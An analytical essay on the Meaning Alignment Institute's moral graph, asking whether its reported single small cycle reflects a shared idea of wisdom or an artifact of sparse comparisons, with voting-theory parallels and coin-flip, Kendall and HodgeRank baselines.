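# Do few cycles in a crowd-built graph of wiser values show a shared idea of wisdom?

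## How the graph of wiser values is built

Moral Graph Elicitation is a procedure for collecting values from a large group of people and arranging those values by which ones the group judges wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed it with a grant from OpenAI and first tried it in 2023 on 500 Americans. The procedure produces a moral graph, a network of values in which each arrow runs from one value to another that people judged wiser. A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to where it started, so that B counts as wiser than A, C as wiser than B, and A as wiser than C. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, report that the participants produced a coherent graph with "only one small cycle".

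Such an orderly result is surprising, because the participants worked separately, came from both sides of US politics, and had abortion as one of their topics. Each participant judged only three moves between values. The graph may have few cycles because the participants share an idea of wisdom, or because the procedure makes cycles unlikely whatever the participants think. Deciding between these explanations requires looking closely at how the graph is built.

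Klingefjord and colleagues want the graph to serve as an alignment target, their term for a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective for an AI model. Existing targets include ratings from paid labellers and short written constitutions of principles. The researchers object that a constitution's principles are vague and that nothing in it settles which principle should take priority in a given conversation. A simple vote on values would settle that, but it would favour the most common values. They wanted a method that could also pick out a value that few people hold but many recognise as better than their own when they see it.

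### Values cards and the meaning of "wiser"

A word like "honesty" is too loose for this purpose, because two people who both claim it may behave differently. One may watch for phrasings that a listener could misread, while the other checks how strong the evidence is before making a claim. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore describe a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, and they count only what matters to the person beyond its usefulness. In their example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend considers whether it is open and whether it allows the intimacy they want from the friendship. Only the second consideration is part of a value, because the first matters only as a means.

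A values card writes such a value down, with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", from the 2023 trial, describes how ChatGPT might advise a parent. The three things on its list are moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of real curiosity, and chances to steer the user towards a passion. The list is the most important part of a card, and in a talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told his audience that they could ignore the title and description at the top.

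Under the paper's formal definition of "wiser" (Definition 2.3), a person considers one value wiser than another in a certain context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. This can happen in two ways. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one all along, an idea the researchers take from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Or it may balance the old value against other things that matter, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. An earlier design document, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, puts the same idea more plainly, calling one consideration "more comprehensive" than another when considering the first without the second is enough.

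For the parenting cards, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, at least where motivation is the problem. Both values aim at something like a child's sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity serves that aim better. Participants did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moved between those two would have decided that a different good matters more. The researchers call that a shift in focus and leave it out of the graph.

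The definition therefore covers only a step from one value to the next, in one context, as one person sees it, and involves no final standard of goodness. Participants do not apply this definition directly. They read a story that the researchers designed to suggest this kind of improvement, then say whether the character became wiser, in whatever sense they give the word. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the stories make participants more likely to use "wiser" in the intended sense but cannot guarantee it.

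### From interview to ranking

A participant first picks one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In the abortion scenario, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the parenting scenario, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks ChatGPT to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

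A chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider. People usually reply with a rule or a slogan, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to look for the value behind it. The chatbot can ask what the participant attends to in similar choices, or what good thing the rule protects. It can ask for a story from the participant's own life, or about a person the participant admires. One woman began by writing that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot's questions led her to describe a time when she had thought she was pregnant, and how she had come to consult the Bible in hard decisions. She ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", which she accepted on the condition that ChatGPT apply it only to fellow Christians. In all, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

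Before the participant sees the finished card, the software checks whether someone else has already expressed the same value. It searches a pool of existing cards for similar attention lists, and a language model decides whether any of them match. The main test is whether a person following one list would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other. If there is a match, the participant sees the older card and says how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool. Asked afterwards, 95% of participants said their final card represented them well.

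This merging affects cycles because judgments from different people can link into a chain, and so close into a cycle, only where the software treats their cards as the same point. Looser merging would join more chains.

The trial also had an intermediate step that creates no links. Participants saw six cards, some from the other two scenarios, and selected the ones that would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They selected 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could also mean that participants responded to how appealing each card was in itself and paid little attention to the question.

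Next, a language model working in the background groups cards that might be more and less wise versions of each other. It draws candidate pairs for comparison from these groups, so nobody goes through every possible pair. For each pair, GPT-4 writes a transition story, a short account of a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. Each comparison also has a context, a short model-written phrase such as "when the user is in distress", which limits where the judgment applies.

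In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator followed strict routines and felt worn out by them. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager reading that took no discipline, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is the better and more lasting way to grow.

Each participant reads three stories, which the software picks for their closeness to the participant's own value, with the two cards shown alongside. Participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser, not which value they like more. According to the paper, they could answer yes, no or not sure. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord describe four options: a gain in wisdom, a loss of wisdom, a switch to an unrelated or parallel concern, or unsure.

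If a majority agrees that the move was a gain, the pair becomes a link in the graph, unless the researchers discard it under their rules for disputed links. Finally, the researchers rank the values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to order web pages. PageRank gives a value credit for each link pointing to it, and more credit if the link comes from a high-ranking value, so a vote for B over A also helps C if other people judged C wiser than B.

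### The size of the 2023 graph

The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. After merging, the final graph had 85 values, about one for every six participants, and 100 links. With three stories each, participants made at most 1,500 judgments, which would average 15 per link if every judgment had gone to a pair in the final graph. Some went to other pairs, so the true average is probably lower. Each link therefore reflects the judgments of a small group, and that group was not a random sample of the 500, because the software showed people stories close to their own concerns.

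In its first report, written in October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute counted 71 potential links with enough votes to consider, fewer than the paper's 100. The paper's count may include links with fewer votes, or may reflect votes that came in later.

Klingefjord and colleagues call the one cycle small without giving its length, and they ignored its links when they ranked the values. All the participants were American, and they leave open how the method would fare in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. A year and a half later, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still listed among its research questions whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations.

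### Cycles, orders and missing links

Some vocabulary from graph theory is needed to see how much "only one small cycle" implies. Take four values, A, B, C and D, and suppose that raters have produced three links:

A → B → C → D

Each arrow points to the wiser value. This graph is acyclic, meaning it has no cycles. The values in any acyclic graph can be put in a line so that every arrow points forward, and here the order is A, B, C, D. Adding an arrow from D to B would create a cycle of B, C and D. No such line would then be possible, because whichever of the three came last would have an arrow pointing back to one of the others. A is not part of the cycle and would still come first.

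A graph can have no cycles and still be far from a full ranking. Suppose the only links are A → B and C → D. Six orders of the four values fit this graph, including A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B, because the raters have said nothing about how the first pair relates to the second.

A related property is transitivity. *Transitivity of preferences*, a 2011 article in *Psychological Review*, gives the usual definition, under which a person, group or society has transitive preferences if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. For wisdom, the condition is that whenever B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, C is also wiser than A. Judgments that are transitive and never favour both directions of the same pair cannot produce a cycle, because C being wiser than A rules out the link from C back to A that would close the loop.

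An acyclic graph need not be transitive. The chain A → B → C → D has no cycles, but it is not transitive because it lacks links from A to C, B to D and A to D. The link from A to C may be missing because the language model never proposed the pair, so nobody was asked about it. Raters may also have seen the pair and judged the two values to be parallel concerns, like curiosity and a healthy family environment. Or they may have disagreed about the link's direction, in which case the researchers dropped it.

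Suppose most raters would have said that A is wiser than C, but the model never proposed that pair, so no one asked them. Their opinions would then contain a cycle, A → B → C → A, but the finished graph would be acyclic because it lacks the one comparison that could have shown the conflict.

This also matters for the ranking, because PageRank passes credit along chains as if wisdom were transitive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and write that it seems to hold for at least one step. As evidence, they cite a question from the end of the trial. Participants saw their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. That is good evidence that people accept the links on either side of their own value, but weaker evidence of transitivity,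 because nobody was asked to compare the two neighbours directly.

### What could keep cycles rare

The favourable reading of the result is that the raters share a construct. Psychologists use this term for a notion that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from people's answers. A construct is shared if different raters have the same one and it causes their judgments. On this reading, the 500 American raters have roughly the same idea of what makes one value wiser than another, and the graph has few cycles because they all use that idea to judge.

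The main alternative is an elicitation artifact, a pattern that comes from how researchers collected or processed the answers rather than from what the raters think. Four features of the procedure could produce one. Raters compared only a small share of the possible pairs, and a graph with so few links may have little room for cycles, even if everyone answered at random. The researchers asked about each story in only one direction, from an old value to a supposedly wiser one, and then removed links whose direction was in dispute, which may be the links most likely to complete a cycle. A language model chose which moves to present and wrote a persuasive story for each, so the order in the graph may come partly from the model. And because every link belongs to a context, two contradictory judgments may be recorded under different contexts and so never form a cycle.

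The raters may also share a standard for something other than wisdom, such as how kind or open-minded a card sounds. Any shared standard would keep the graph nearly free of cycles, and that result would not be an artifact in this sense.

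## Why few cycles might show a shared idea of wisdom

One person who judged every pair of values could keep the answers consistent by remembering earlier ones. The 500 participants in the 2023 trial had no such help, since each worked alone and judged only three stories. If their links fit together anyway, something must have kept them in line, and a common idea of wisdom is an obvious candidate. The argument runs as follows:

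1. Suppose that all raters order values by one standard. Then every link runs from a lower place in that order to a higher one, whoever supplied it, and no chain of links can return to its start.
2. Suppose instead that each rater has a private standard, or that each political or religious group has its own. Then links from different raters will sometimes conflict, and some of these conflicts will close into cycles.
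3. The 2023 graph has 100 links and only one small cycle.
4. So the raters probably had a common standard. Since the researchers asked who had become wiser, that standard is probably an idea of wisdom.

If raters applied a common standard without error, it would follow almost by logic alone that the graph had no cycles. In practice, raters misread stories and click the wrong button, so even a common standard would leave a few stray links, which could create one small cycle.

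Private standards can produce a cycle. Suppose three raters compare three values for advising someone in distress: giving clear rules, giving comfort and asking hard questions. The first rater prizes warmth and thinks a person who moves from rules to comfort has become wiser. The second prizes independence and thinks the same of a move from comfort to hard questions. The third prizes certainty and thinks the same of a move from hard questions to rules. Each rater is honest and could rank all three values without contradiction, but together their links form a cycle. If all three had used the same standard, whatever it was, their links would have fitted a single order.

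### What the researchers predicted

The Meaning Alignment Institute explained what cycles would mean before it had any data. In a hypothetical example from its August 2023 design document, a participant named Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The researchers suggested counting Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too, because Alice has in effect called Betty a good judge of such matters. They thought this would be especially fair if the graph had no cycles. In that case, they wrote, the graph would have a clear "wisdom gradient", a direction from less to more wise on which users roughly agree even when they choose different values for themselves.

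The researchers hoped that cycles would be rare. They expected them where a question was really about power, so that one group could win only if another lost. People in such a dispute would stop asking what was wise and claim that their own group's value was the more comprehensive one. The researchers proposed to remove the links involved, erase the related votes and leave the dispute to some other procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues still interpret cycles this way in the 2024 paper, and suggest settling such questions by a vote or by giving people separate, personalised models.

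The result is a test of sorts because the researchers committed themselves in advance. They also chose topics on which Americans were likely to disagree. Many cycles in the abortion links would have counted against a wisdom gradient on abortion.

The test was lenient, though. The researchers didn't say how many cycles would have been too many. If they had found too many, they could have blamed a struggle for power and still believed that people agree about wisdom whenever they are thinking about it. There are also more possibilities than the two they described. The three raters in the example above produce a cycle without any struggle for power, and a graph might lack cycles without having a gradient.

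The procedure also tries to screen out power struggles before they reach the graph. The chatbot looks for personal values behind group goals, and the later questions are about what is wise, not what would help the participant's side. If this screening works, few cycles may only mean that people had stopped fighting for their group, which they could do while still disagreeing about wisdom.

The predicted graph also differs from the finished one in what a link represents. In the design document, each link was one person's vote, so two people who disagreed about a pair of values would create links in both directions, the shortest possible cycle. In the finished 2023 graph, each link combines several people's votes, and the researchers dropped pairs whose direction was disputed. Their count of cycles therefore leaves out the simplest kind of conflict they had predicted.

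### Other evidence of agreement

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that participants overwhelmingly agreed on the direction of the moves they judged. This agreement is a more direct test of a common standard than the number of cycles, because it compares different people's answers to the same question. But the people who agreed on a move had all read the same story in favour of it.

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, Republicans and Democrats chose slightly different values, but in many cases they agreed that a third value was wiser than either. To confirm this, the researchers searched for cases in which a Republican had voted for value A, a Democrat had voted for value B, and each had judged value C wiser than their own choice. Such cases should be uncommon if each party had its own standard and put its own values at the top, so the finding is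 some evidence against rival party standards.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many pairs of people failed to agree, which a search for agreeing pairs does not count. Suppose ten Republicans and ten Democrats each read a story that ends in C, and only three on each side think the character became wiser. Most people rejected the move to C, yet the search can still return nine agreeing pairs, because each of the three Republicans matches each of the three Democrats. The two people in a pair also answered different questions, one about A and C and the other about B and C, so they may have had different reasons for preferring C.

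Klingefjord and colleagues also give an example of what they wanted the method to do, which was to bring out a value that few people hold but many recognise as wiser. They found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these women, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. As more participants added links, it rose towards the top by PageRank, while its place in a simple vote count slipped slightly. This fits the idea that people without the experience can recognise the wisdom of those who had it. But it is one value from about 13 conversations, and a card that was simply appealing would have risen in the same way.

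In the paper's main text, the researchers report that 89% of participants thought their value had a fair place in the graph. In an appendix, they say that they asked people whose value had lost to a wiser one, and that 89% endorsed the winner over their own. Both passages probably describe the same answers, because the appendix refers to the main text for the number. The appendix's version would be stronger evidence of a common standard, because putting someone else's value above one's own is a concession, whereas a person who calls a position fair may only mean that they have no complaint.

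The paper also relies on this figure when it says that transitivity "seems to hold for at least one step", although participants never compared their value's two neighbours with each other. The version in the appendix would test transitivity only if the winning value was two or more links above the participant's own, and the main text says it was a neighbour. The paper reports no comparison group that saw the neighbours swapped, so we don't know how many people would have called the wrong order fair.

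### A parallel in voting theory

Political theorists have studied a similar puzzle about elections. Majority votes can run in a circle even when every voter is consistent, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three voters rank three ways to generate electricity:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coal | Gas | Wind |
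| 2 | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| 3 | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Two of the three prefer coal to gas, two prefer gas to wind, and two prefer wind to coal. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have another.

In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority votes never run in a circle when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings along the same line. A ranking is single-peaked if the voter has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. In our example, the line runs from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, with coal first, then gas, then wind. Voters 1 and 2 have single-peaked rankings along this line. Voter 3 does not, because the favourite is wind, at one end, and the second choice is coal, at the other. If voter 3 put gas second and coal third, gas would beat both coal and wind by two votes to one, and the cycle would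 be gone.

In *Two concepts of agreement* (2002), the political philosopher Christian List drew on this result to distinguish substantive agreement from meta-agreement. People agree substantively if they rank the options in the same way. They agree at a meta-level if they see the choice as being about the same thing, such as cost against cleanliness, even if they want different outcomes. Meta-agreement can prevent cycles if people settle on one dimension, place the options along it in the same order, and each rank the options by their distance from a favourite. John Dryzek and List argued in 2003 that discussion helps people settle on a dimension, because people who must give reasons to one another tend to identify the dimensions that matter (quoted in Ottonelli and Porello, 2012, *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*).

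There is evidence that discussion has this effect. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used data from nine deliberative polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of citizens, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and interview them again. For each of 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy, List and his co-authors calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line.

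On average, this share rose by ten percentage points over the weekend. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share their property-tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share did not rise on average across the three most prominent issues. It rose by 15 points among participants who knew most about the issue at the end and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues, so people came to see the choice in more similar terms without agreeing more on what to choose.

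If the moral graph works in a similar way, the near-absence of cycles could be a sign that raters understand the choices between values in the same terms. Klingefjord and colleagues say their transition stories borrow from deliberative democracy, because raters read the reasoning behind a move before they judge it. But reading three stories on one's own involves much less deliberation than a weekend of discussion. Participants in the polls also ranked every option, so the researchers could check whether their rankings shared a structure. Raters of the moral graph made only three judgments each, which is too few for that check.

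Orderly rankings also don't prove that people think about an issue in the same way. List himself points out that meta-agreement is sufficient for single-peaked rankings but not necessary. For example, List and colleagues suggest that voters may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings are nearly single-peaked, the voters' will be too.

Simulations also suggest that meta-agreement and orderly preferences can each occur without the other. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, modelled deliberation on a computer and found that it tended to bring rankings closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties between favourites. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to make the group's preferences irrational. Both results held whether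 or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

Sahrani's master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (2025), repeated part of this work and concluded that the original model can make rankings more nearly single-peaked without capturing meta-agreement at all. In Sahrani's own model, where voters also discuss where candidates stand on several policies, adding meta-agreement could reduce the number of cycles. Meta-agreement may therefore be one of several causes of orderly preferences.

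Ottonelli and Porello raise a different objection, which changes what to expect from a shared idea of wisdom. People value only one end of some scales they use to justify a choice. For example, hardly anyone defends a policy by calling it the least efficient. So if people agree that efficiency is what matters, and agree on how efficient each option is, they will all rank the options the same way. People can share a dimension and still rank the options differently only if each end stands for something people value, such as productivity at one end and fairness at the other.

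Raters are also unlikely to argue for the less wise value. If they share one standard of wisdom and understand the cards and stories in the same way, they should therefore agree on the direction of every link they judge, which is a much stronger result than avoiding cycles. List's theory, by contrast, explains how people who want different things can still vote without producing cycles. A natural way to look for a shared idea of wisdom is to check how often people who judged the same pair gave the same answer.

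Even if raters agreed completely on the order of values, they might not share the same idea of wisdom. Ottonelli and Porello note that many kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning quite different things by equality. Similarly, three raters might all call a value wiser because one finds it kinder, another more honest and a third more practical.

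### How far few cycles raise the odds

The deliberative polls also show how little the absence of a cycle can reveal. On all 13 issues that List and colleagues studied, one option beat or tied with every other in majority votes even before deliberation, which rules out a cycle among the leading options. Yet on six of those issues, no single ordering of the options along a line fit the rankings of even half the participants at that stage.

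In one of the Texas polls, 232 people ranked five goals for electricity supply. The best line suited only 24% of them, and the lowest possible figure for five options is 13% if nobody ranks two options equally. Only 83 people put renewable energy first, but it still beat or tied each of the other goals. The existence of a winner therefore doesn't show that most people shared a dimension.

Likewise, few cycles in the moral graph support a common standard only to the extent that they are more likely with one than without one. This is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing few cycles if there is a common standard, divided by the probability of seeing few if there isn't. Multiplying the earlier odds of a common standard by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

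Imagine 200 populations, of which 100 have a common standard of wisdom and 100 do not, and suppose that researchers build a graph like the one from 2023 in each. Say that 95 of the populations with a common standard produce at most one small cycle, and that errors spoil the other five. What a graph with few cycles then shows depends on how the populations without a common standard behave:

| Graphs with few cycles among the 100 populations without a common standard | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a graph with few cycles comes from a population with a common standard |
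|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 76 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 95 | 1 | 50% |

These invented numbers show what the argument depends on. In the top row, 105 graphs have few cycles and 95 of them come from populations with a common standard, so finding few cycles is strong evidence of one. In the middle row, few cycles are likely with or without a common standard, so finding them raises the probability of one only from 50% to 56%. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at about 70% with the top row's numbers, but at only 24% with the middle row's. We would expect the bottom row if the populations without a common standard of wisdom all shared some other standard, such as kindness, because their links would fit together just as well.

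The 2023 trial produced only one graph, so it cannot show how often people without a common standard would produce a similar one. That depends partly on how the 100 links are arranged, because links that don't form a closed loop cannot make a cycle, whichever way they point. The coin-flip baseline gives a first estimate. It is the number of cycles we would expect if every link in the same graph pointed in a random direction.

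## Cycles expected by chance when few pairs are compared

The 85 values in the 2023 graph make 3,570 possible pairs (85 × 84 ÷ 2), and its 100 links cover at most 2.8% of them.

The number of cycles a graph can contain depends on its loops. A loop is a chain of links that returns to its start, whichever way the arrows point. It is a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way round.

To count the loops, imagine adding links one at a time to 85 unconnected values. Joining them all into one piece takes 84 links and creates no loops. Every further link connects two values that already have a route between them, so it closes a loop. In general, the number of independent loops is

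L = E − V + C

where E is the number of links, V the number of values and C the number of separate pieces. If the 2023 graph is in one piece, L is 100 − 85 + 1 = 16. Each extra piece adds one, so three pieces would give 18. The graph can contain more loops than this, because loops combine: two triangles that share a side also outline a four-sided loop.

### The coin-flip baseline

Suppose that the 100 links fall at random among the 3,570 pairs, and that a coin flip decides the direction of each. There are 98,770 ways to choose three values out of 85. Three values form a triangle only if all three of their pairs have links, and the chance of that is

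(100 ÷ 3,570) × (99 ÷ 3,569) × (98 ÷ 3,568)

or about 1 in 47,000. We should therefore expect about 2.1 triangles in the whole graph. The three arrows of a triangle can point in eight combinations, and two of these run in a circle, so each triangle has a 1 in 4 chance of being a cycle. That makes 0.53 cycles of three values.

The same steps work for longer loops. There are about 6.1 million possible four-sided loops. Each has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of having all four links, so we expect 3.5 complete loops. Two of the 16 ways to point the arrows run in a circle, so we expect 0.44 cycles of four values.

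| Length of loop | Expected loops | Chance that a loop is a cycle | Expected cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1 in 4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1 in 8 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1 in 16 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 1 in 32 | 0.34 |
| 7 or more | – | – | 1.9 |
| All lengths | – | – | 3.6 |

If "small" means three or four values, coin flips would produce about one small cycle on average, the number Klingefjord and colleagues report.

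A general formula gives almost the same answer. *Looplessness in networks is linked to trophic coherence* (Johnson and Jones, 2015) derives the expected number of cycles of length k in random directed networks as αᵏ ÷ k, where α measures how many onward links a typical chain can follow at each step. With links placed and directed at random, α is roughly the number of links divided by the number of values, here 1.18. This gives 0.54 cycles of three values and 0.48 of four. Both figures are slightly too high because the formula assumes a very large network.

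The value of α also shows how close the 2023 graph is to a threshold at 1. Below that threshold, chains and cycles become rarer as they get longer, while above it longer chains are more numerous and long cycles are common. A random graph with 85 values and 100 links is just above the threshold, and one with the same number of values but 80 links would be just below it.

However, the study found only one cycle of any length, while coin flips would produce 3.6 on average. This average is a little misleading because long cycles tend to share links, so a few graphs with many cycles raise it. An approximate count of the acyclic graphs of this size suggests that about 20% of coin-flip graphs would have no cycles. About 75% would have at most one cycle of three or four values. The share with at most one cycle of any length must lie between these two figures.

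If 95% of populations with a common standard would produce at most one cycle, compared with 20% to 75% of coin-flip graphs, the likelihood ratio from the previous section is between about 1.3 and 4.8. A sceptic who gave a common standard a 20% chance would then raise that to between 24% and 54%. Finding only one small cycle is therefore evidence for a common standard, but weaker evidence than it sounds.

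### How the arrangement of links changes the baseline

The 2023 links were not placed at random. Participants discussed three scenarios, and if links mostly join values from the same scenario, the graph is closer to three separate graphs with about 28 values and 33 links each. In a smaller graph, two values linked to the same third value are more likely to be linked to each other, forming a triangle. Each of the three graphs would have about 2.0 triangles and 3.0 four-sided loops, of which 0.88 would be short cycles, or 2.6 across all three graphs. Only about 26% of such sets would have at most one short cycle, so the reported result would be more surprising than if the links were placed at random.

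Pairing similar values has a much larger effect. Suppose the language model had sorted the 85 values into 17 groups of five and drawn pairs only from within them. Each group has 10 pairs, so there would be 170 candidate pairs, and 100 links would cover 59% of them. The graph would have about 34 triangles and 30 four-sided loops. If coin flips decided the direction of each link, about 12 of these would be cycles. Finding only one cycle would then be strong evidence that raters did not judge at random.

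The arrangement of links also determines how well a count of cycles can measure agreement. Suppose that a common order of values exists and that each link follows it with probability q, independently of the others. A triangle is then a cycle with probability q(1 − q). This is 25% for coin flips, 19% if three links in four follow the order, and 9% if nine in ten do. The table shows the expected number of cycles of three or four values in each arrangement:

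| Share of links that follow the common order | One random graph | Three separate scenarios | 17 groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 1.0 | 2.6 | 12.3 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random graph, finding one short cycle is about as likely if coin flips set the direction of each link as it is if three out of four links follow a common order. In the grouped graph, one cycle would suggest that nearly all links follow a common order.

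The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of triangles and other short loops in the 2023 graph, which the paper doesn't report. Klingefjord and colleagues put the graph online, so anyone with the list of links could count these loops. A better baseline would keep the actual 100 links in place, choose each one's direction by coin flip, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often at most one cycle appears.

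Such a simulation would also correct smaller errors in the estimate. A random graph of this size would leave about eight values with no links, whereas all 85 values in the real graph may have at least one. Spreading links more evenly leaves fewer to form loops. But if some popular values have many links, there will be more loops than in a random graph. Links also belong to contexts, and counting cycles separately in each context would lower the expected number further.

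Coin flips would be an extreme case of having no common standard. Some values may win or lose nearly every comparison for reasons unrelated to wisdom. A value can't belong to a cycle if its links all point towards it or all point away from it.

Johnson and Jones found that this kind of structure explains much of the lack of cycles in nature. They compared 62 networks, including food webs, gene networks and trade between countries. Their main measure was trophic coherence, or how neatly a network falls into levels, as when plants feed herbivores and herbivores feed carnivores. In 87% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a network had cycles using only this measure and the number of links into and out of each point. Of the 42 food webs, 31 had no cycles, while all seven metabolic networks had them.

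The study also gives a reason to be careful about inferring causes from missing cycles, which are compatible with more than one underlying structure. In one standard model of food webs, species are strictly ranked and each can eat only those below it. The model never produces a cycle, but its networks do not fall into especially neat levels. In the moral graph, a layered arrangement could come from the raters' shared standard or from the choice of which values to offer as improvements on others.

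### Whether the same people judge every pair

The 1 in 4 chance that a triangle forms a cycle assumes that its three links are independent. They aren't if the same people judge all three, because each person's own consistency makes the majority's verdicts form a cycle less often.

Voting theorists have worked out the size of this effect for voters whose rankings are completely random. Suppose that many voters each rank three options, with all six rankings equally likely. The majority preference runs in a circle with probability

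1/4 − (3 ÷ 2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

The 1/3 is the correlation between a voter's answers on two pairs that share an option. It arises because each voter's answers are consistent with one another. If a different group of voters judges each pair, this correlation is zero, the second term disappears, and the probability of a cycle is 25%. If only three voters judge all the pairs, the probability is 5.6%.

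These voters have nothing in common, yet their majority verdicts contain a cycle less than 10% of the time. Cycles are even rarer among real voters, appearing in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests reconstructed from ballots in elections run by the Electoral Reform Society.

Using different raters for different links therefore makes the moral graph a better test than an election with the same number of options. But the raters may not have differed much from link to link. The software chose stories close to each participant's own value, so people with similar values probably saw many of the same stories, and one person's three stories could cover all three sides of a triangle. If the same people had judged every side of each triangle, the 2.1 triangles in a random graph would yield about 0.2 cycles instead of 0.53. The real figure is probably between these two, and calculating it would require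 a record of who judged which pair.

### Measuring consistency with all pairs

The standard way to measure consistency dates from 1940, when the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are groups of three items where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their method needs only the number of comparisons each item wins. In a group of three that is not circular, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with *a* wins does this in *a*(*a* − 1) ÷ 2 groups. Adding these up over all items gives the number of consistent groups, and the rest are circular.

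For example, suppose that four items win 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. Each item with two wins beats both others in one group of three, and the items with one win never do. There are four groups of three, so the remaining two must be circular, which is the most possible with four items. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest possible number, so it is 0 here and would be 1 for a perfect ranking.

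If raters had compared all 3,570 pairs of the 85 values, coin flips would have produced about 24,700 circular triads, give or take a few hundred, and a coefficient of about 0.03. Almost any agreement would stand out against these figures. In the sparse random graph, coin flips produce half a circular triad on average.

Kendall's coefficient can't be calculated from the 2023 graph, because it needs a complete network, in which every item is compared with every other (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020, *The Network HHD*). A value with few wins in the 2023 graph might have lost often or might have few links. The coefficient also counts only triangles, so it misses a cycle of four values with no links between opposite members.

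HodgeRank avoids both problems. Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) for rankings with many missing comparisons. It uses the strength of each comparison as well as its direction. It gives every item a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the measured strengths as closely as possible. The part of the measured strengths that the scores can't account for is cyclic.

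Suppose raters favour B over A by 2 points, C over B by 2, and C over A by only 1. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. They give gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so each is off by one point. The squared strengths add up to 9 and the squared errors add up to 3, so a third of the total is cyclic, even though the arrows form no cycle.

Jiang and colleagues call the leftover part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is large, no single ranking represents the data well. They also split it into inconsistency within triangles and inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. In their example, food lovers might disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency is then local, and the ranking of the two groups is still sound.

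In a sparse graph, however, a small leftover part is not much of a certificate. A graph without loops has no leftover part at all, because scores can always be found that match every link exactly. Strang and colleagues worked out how much inconsistency to expect in graphs with loops. They imagined competitors with random traits, where the traits of two competitors determine how strongly one is favoured over the other. The expected cyclic share is then

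(1 − 2ρ) × L ÷ E

where ρ is the correlation between how well A does against B and how well A does against C. It runs from 0, where a competitor's result against one opponent tells us nothing about its result against another, to 1/2, where a single set of scores explains everything.

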